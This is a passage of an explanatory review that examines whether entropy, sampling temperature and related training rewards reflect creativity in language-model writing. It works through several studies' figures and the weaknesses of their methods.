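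| Temperature | First places from GPT-4o | First places from Gemini | Sampled tokens outside the recorded top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 217 | 248 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 293 | 321 | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | At most 1 | At most 1 | 88% |

The researchers recorded the 100 most likely tokens at each step for temperatures 0.3 and 0.8, and the 200 most likely at 1.5. At 1.5, the model was therefore sampling most of its words from far down its list, which is not very different from what the random-word program does. Three co-authors also ranked the responses to 150 prompts without seeing the temperatures. They placed the responses at 1.5 last almost every time and had no clear preference between 0.3 and 0.8.

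Higher average entropy predicted a lower creativity ranking, with a rank correlation of about 0.76 in size, but nearly all of that correlation comes from the incoherent responses sampled at temperature 1.5. Each prompt has three responses. When the 1.5 response ranks last, a measure that simply rises with temperature has a correlation of 1 in size if the 0.3 response beats the 0.8 response, and 0.5 if it loses. If each wins about half the time, the average is about 0.75. Parupudi and colleagues report a better measure, which reaches 0.92, but a measure that only separated the incoherent response from the other two, and treated those two as tied, would reach at least 0.87. They acknowledge that their token-level measures cannot separate the two coherent temperatures. The experiment therefore shows that very high entropy ruins text, but not whether entropy helps to identify the more creative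 of two readable responses.

Temperature may also have little effect on a model's stories. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) varied it from 0.2 to 1.0 for a group of OLMo models and found an appreciable effect on only one, the version trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. That model's self-similarity score fell from 99.2 to 76.9, but its stories were still rarely judged closer to a human-written one.

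Random answers can score as creative on tests that reward distance between words. In the divergent association task, the test-taker lists words that are as unrelated as possible. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) gave this task to several families of language models and found that higher temperatures raised the scores of some families and lowered those of others. Under one common measure of distance in meaning, no family at any temperature beat a baseline that involved no creativity.

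### Surprise and the people who rate it

Human ratings depend on the rater. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked 60 people and 60 language models to write stories of up to five sentences around three given words, such as *stamp*, *letter* and *send*. They kept 431 stories after removing those that were too short or too long. Two graduate psychology students with creative-writing experience rated all of them without knowing which ones people had written. Three language models also rated all of them, and 96 members of the public rated a subset.

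The researchers also measured surprise, which is different from surprisal. They calculated how far apart in meaning the main words of each sentence were, and then how much this distance changed from one sentence to the next. By this measure, the human stories were more surprising than the models' stories. They were also more novel and more varied. The phrase "in the heart of the" occurred 33 times in the models' stories, while no five-word phrase occurred more than twice in the human stories.

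The experts' ratings generally agreed with these measures, but the public and the language models rated the models' stories as more creative. Ismayilzada and colleagues found that linguistic complexity, including the number of words, drove those ratings, while the experts paid more attention to meaning. In the storytelling experiment, a language model awarded the creativity scores and the stories grew longer, so a rise in the scores may reflect longer, more complex prose, even if an expert would find the ideas no more original.

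These results support a link, at least for experts, between creativity and surprise in the meaning of successive sentences. The study did not test whether entropy per word predicts creativity. A model could produce high surprise of this kind with no entropy by moving between distant subjects in a fixed, memorized order.

### Training a model to be less predictable

In *Policy Split*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) claim that raising a model's entropy makes it a more creative writer. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems in two modes. In the normal mode, they rewarded only correct answers. In the high-entropy mode, they used a system prompt to instruct the model to "explore a unique thought process", and the training also favoured unlikely tokens and differences from the normal mode.

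Yao and colleagues then had the 8-billion-parameter versions write stories for 13 prompts, apparently eight stories for each. GPT-5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 graded the stories from 0 to 10 on creativity and four other qualities. The table shows the creativity scores, scaled to 100, with the entropy they measured on reasoning tests. They do not report entropy for the stories.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Entropy on reasoning tests (bits per token) | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
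|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.45 | 57.7 | 81.5 | 89.6 |
| GRPO | 0.44 | 55.3 | 80.7 | 89.0 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 0.61 | 57.0 | 80.8 | 88.9 |
| Policy Split, normal mode | 0.70 | 57.9 | 81.9 | 89.2 |
| Policy Split, high-entropy mode | 0.88 | 62.5 | 84.4 | 90.4 |

The normal mode had 56% more entropy than the original model, but its creativity scores were nearly the same. An ordinary entropy bonus didn't raise scores above the original's either. Only the high-entropy mode scored clearly higher, but it was also the only version in the table instructed to look for unusual ideas, so either the entropy or the instructions could explain the gain. Separating the two would require stories from the original model with the same instructions, which the paper doesn't report. Those instructions hardly changed the original model's entropy on the reasoning tests, but they could still change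 the plots it chooses.

The gain also depends on the judge. It is 4.8 points with GPT-5, or about half a point on the original scale, but only 0.8 with DeepSeek-V3. No people rated the stories. *Policy Split* is therefore decent evidence that training and instructions together can produce stories that language models rate as more creative, but weak evidence that the entropy was responsible.

Rewarding entropy too strongly can make a model less accurate. When Yao and colleagues roughly tripled their entropy bonus for the smallest model, its entropy rose from 0.82 to 1.54 bits per token and its accuracy on the reasoning tests fell from 56.8% to 49.2%.

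Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem and a likely cause in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*. When they trained a model on mathematics with a term that favours entropy, entropy shot up and reward fell sharply. They attribute this to outputs that earned no reward, where the algorithm could still improve its objective by making the model less certain. This usually made the answers worse, because there are many more ways to write nonsense than sense, and raising entropy without guidance from a reward mostly produces more nonsense. Training became much more stable once they applied the term only to correct outputs.

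In separate experiments on general requests, Pan and colleagues compared their method with ordinary preference training in four models. Their method gave higher diversity and higher quality scores from GPT-4o in all four. For the two larger models, though, the difference in quality was too small to mean much. More entropy need not lower quality, as long as something else in the training protects quality. In mathematics, a program can do this by checking the answer, but for stories the protection depends on how good the judge is.

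### Human writing as a yardstick

If neither very low nor very high entropy is good, the level of human writing might seem a natural target. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model calibrated if its own text is as surprising to it, on average, as human text is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\log \pi(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{human}}\big[-\log \pi(y)\big]$$

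The left side is the model's entropy and the right side is its log loss on human writing. Models tend to write incoherently when their entropy is too high and repeat themselves when it is too low.

Cao and colleagues gave models the first 128 tokens of human-written encyclopedia articles, stories and computer programs, and had them continue for up to 1,024 tokens. In base models, entropy started near the log loss and rose as the text went on, while the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. The researchers suggest that a model sometimes produces a rare token it has learned little about, which disrupts everything that follows. Larger models had almost the same problem with prose. At the rate the researchers estimate, cutting the error to a tenth could take ten billion times as much training data.

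Instruction tuning lowered entropy, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little. It also raised the loss on human text, meaning the tuned models gave lower probability to what people write. A fall in entropy can therefore bring a rambling base model closer to human writing or move a tuned model further from it. The storytelling students were small base models sampled at temperature 1, so their entropy may well have been too high already, although stories of 90 tokens leave little room for drift. Measuring their log loss on human stories of the same length would show whether it was.

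*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) suggests that language models write less varied text than they were trained on. Wu and Farnia took prefixes of three to five tokens from the training data of three open model families, and compared the next two to four tokens in the data with those the models generated. The models' continuations always had lower conditional entropy. For OLMo, the effective number of continuations was 339 in the training data and 297 in the model's unrestricted samples.

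The studies disagree even about Pythia, a family that both tested, but they measure different things. Wu and Farnia look at a few tokens, while the excess that Cao and colleagues found builds up over hundreds. Wu and Farnia also compute entropy from similarities between texts. When OLMo always picks the likeliest token, each prefix has exactly one possible continuation, so ordinary conditional entropy is zero and the effective number should be 1, but their measure gives 219. It must therefore include differences between the continuations of different prefixes, so it isn't a measure of entropy per word. Their finding still suggests that models cover a narrower range than their training data, in a sense closer to meaning than to token probabilities.

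Matching human entropy would not guarantee good writing. The random-word program gives each of its words a probability of 1/1,000, so its entropy is 9.97 bits per word, and so is its surprisal on any human text that uses only those words. The program is perfectly calibrated for such texts because calibration only compares these two averages, and both can be wrong by the same amount.

Good writing also doesn't require as much entropy as human writing has. A model that could write only one story would have zero entropy, even if the story was brilliant. The human figure pools the work of many authors, most of whom are not excellent novelists, and the entropy of a mixture is at least the average entropy of its parts. A model that wrote like one consistently excellent novelist should therefore have lower entropy than the pool. In Olmo 3, the judge greatly preferred the finished models' stories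 to the base model's, even though the finished models' stories were much more similar to one another.

### What entropy can still indicate

The best argument for entropy as a sign of creativity is that a model with none can only repeat itself. Even if its one story is original, it can't write another. A model therefore needs some unpredictability to keep producing new work, but unpredictability is far from sufficient.

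Text that is too predictable also deserves distrust. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but seeing it would be astonishing. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to explain why a model's most probable texts are often dull or repetitive. The paper proposes that natural text keeps the surprisal of each word close to the model's entropy at that point. Sampling words this way produced stories and summaries about as good as those from standard methods, with fewer bad repetitions. On this view, text can sound unnatural because its words are either too surprising or too predictable.

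The right level of entropy also seems to vary with the kind of writing. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) estimates the sampling temperature that best fits various human texts. Most were close to 1, but jokes were at 1.1 and computer code at 0.9. The paper presents this as confirmation that creativity needs a flatter distribution. The difference is in the expected direction, but jokes may differ from code in many ways besides creativity, so this is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

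Entropy is most useful as a warning at the extremes, where very low entropy suggests repetitive text and very high entropy suggests incoherent text. Between those extremes, a difference in entropy between two models is meaningful only if their outputs answer the same prompt and are about equally good by some independent standard. The outputs of the model with higher entropy can then vary more, although they may differ only in their choice of synonyms.

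### Rewarding originality directly

Researchers who want original outputs increasingly reward them directly. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that token entropy is a poor substitute because it can count two presentations of the same idea as different. For example, two solutions to $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$ may both use the quadratic formula and differ only in how many steps they show, whereas factoring the equation into $(x-2)(x-3) = 0$ is a different approach.

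In this method, the model makes eight attempts at each problem, and a larger model groups the attempts by strategy. The training algorithm then divides each attempt's advantage by $f^{\alpha}$, where $f$ is the number of attempts in its group and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose six attempts solve the equation with the formula, one solves it by factoring and one fails. In ordinary GRPO, the seven correct attempts each have an advantage of 0.38, so training reinforces the formula six times as strongly as factoring. With $\alpha = 1$, each formula solution gets 0.063 and the factoring solution keeps its 0.38, so training reinforces the two strategies equally. It still discourages the failed attempt, however unusual its strategy.

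Hu and colleagues tested this on mathematics, physics and medicine. Qwen2.5-7B's chance of solving a problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, averaged over budgets of 1 to 64 attempts, was 13.1% before any reward training, 11.6% after ordinary reward training and 16.0% with this approach. The gains on medical questions were under one percentage point. They did not test stories, where a judge would have to decide which plots count as the same.

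*Training Emergent Joint Associations* (Singh, Singha and colleagues, 2025) did include storytelling. It adapted four measures from psychological tests of creativity: how unusual a text's associations are, how many it has, how many different subjects they cover and how fully the text develops them. Language models graded each output on these measures. Storytelling scores improved by 9.8% to 13.4% in the three models reported, and the reward correlated at 0.78 with people's creativity ratings of a sample of stories. But another language model graded the storytelling test, and Singh and colleagues themselves raise the problem of circularity. A model may learn to produce what language models rate as creative, and Ismayilzada and colleagues found that such ratings differ from those of experts.

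Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, tried to base the reward on expert taste. Professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. The researchers used these choices, along with judgments on which several language models agreed, to train a judge model that explains which continuation is better. It agreed with human judges 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. During training, the researchers gave extra weight to the judge's confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers, using entropy to measure the judge's confidence rather than a story's creativity.

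These rewards use different standards of originality. Hu and colleagues compare a solution with the model's other attempts, Singh and colleagues use a language model's judgment of what is unusual, and Li and colleagues use screenwriters' preferences, which also cover plot and character. None of the rewards checks for a match in existing writing. A model that recited a little-known short story from its training data could score well on all three, even with an entropy per word close to zero.
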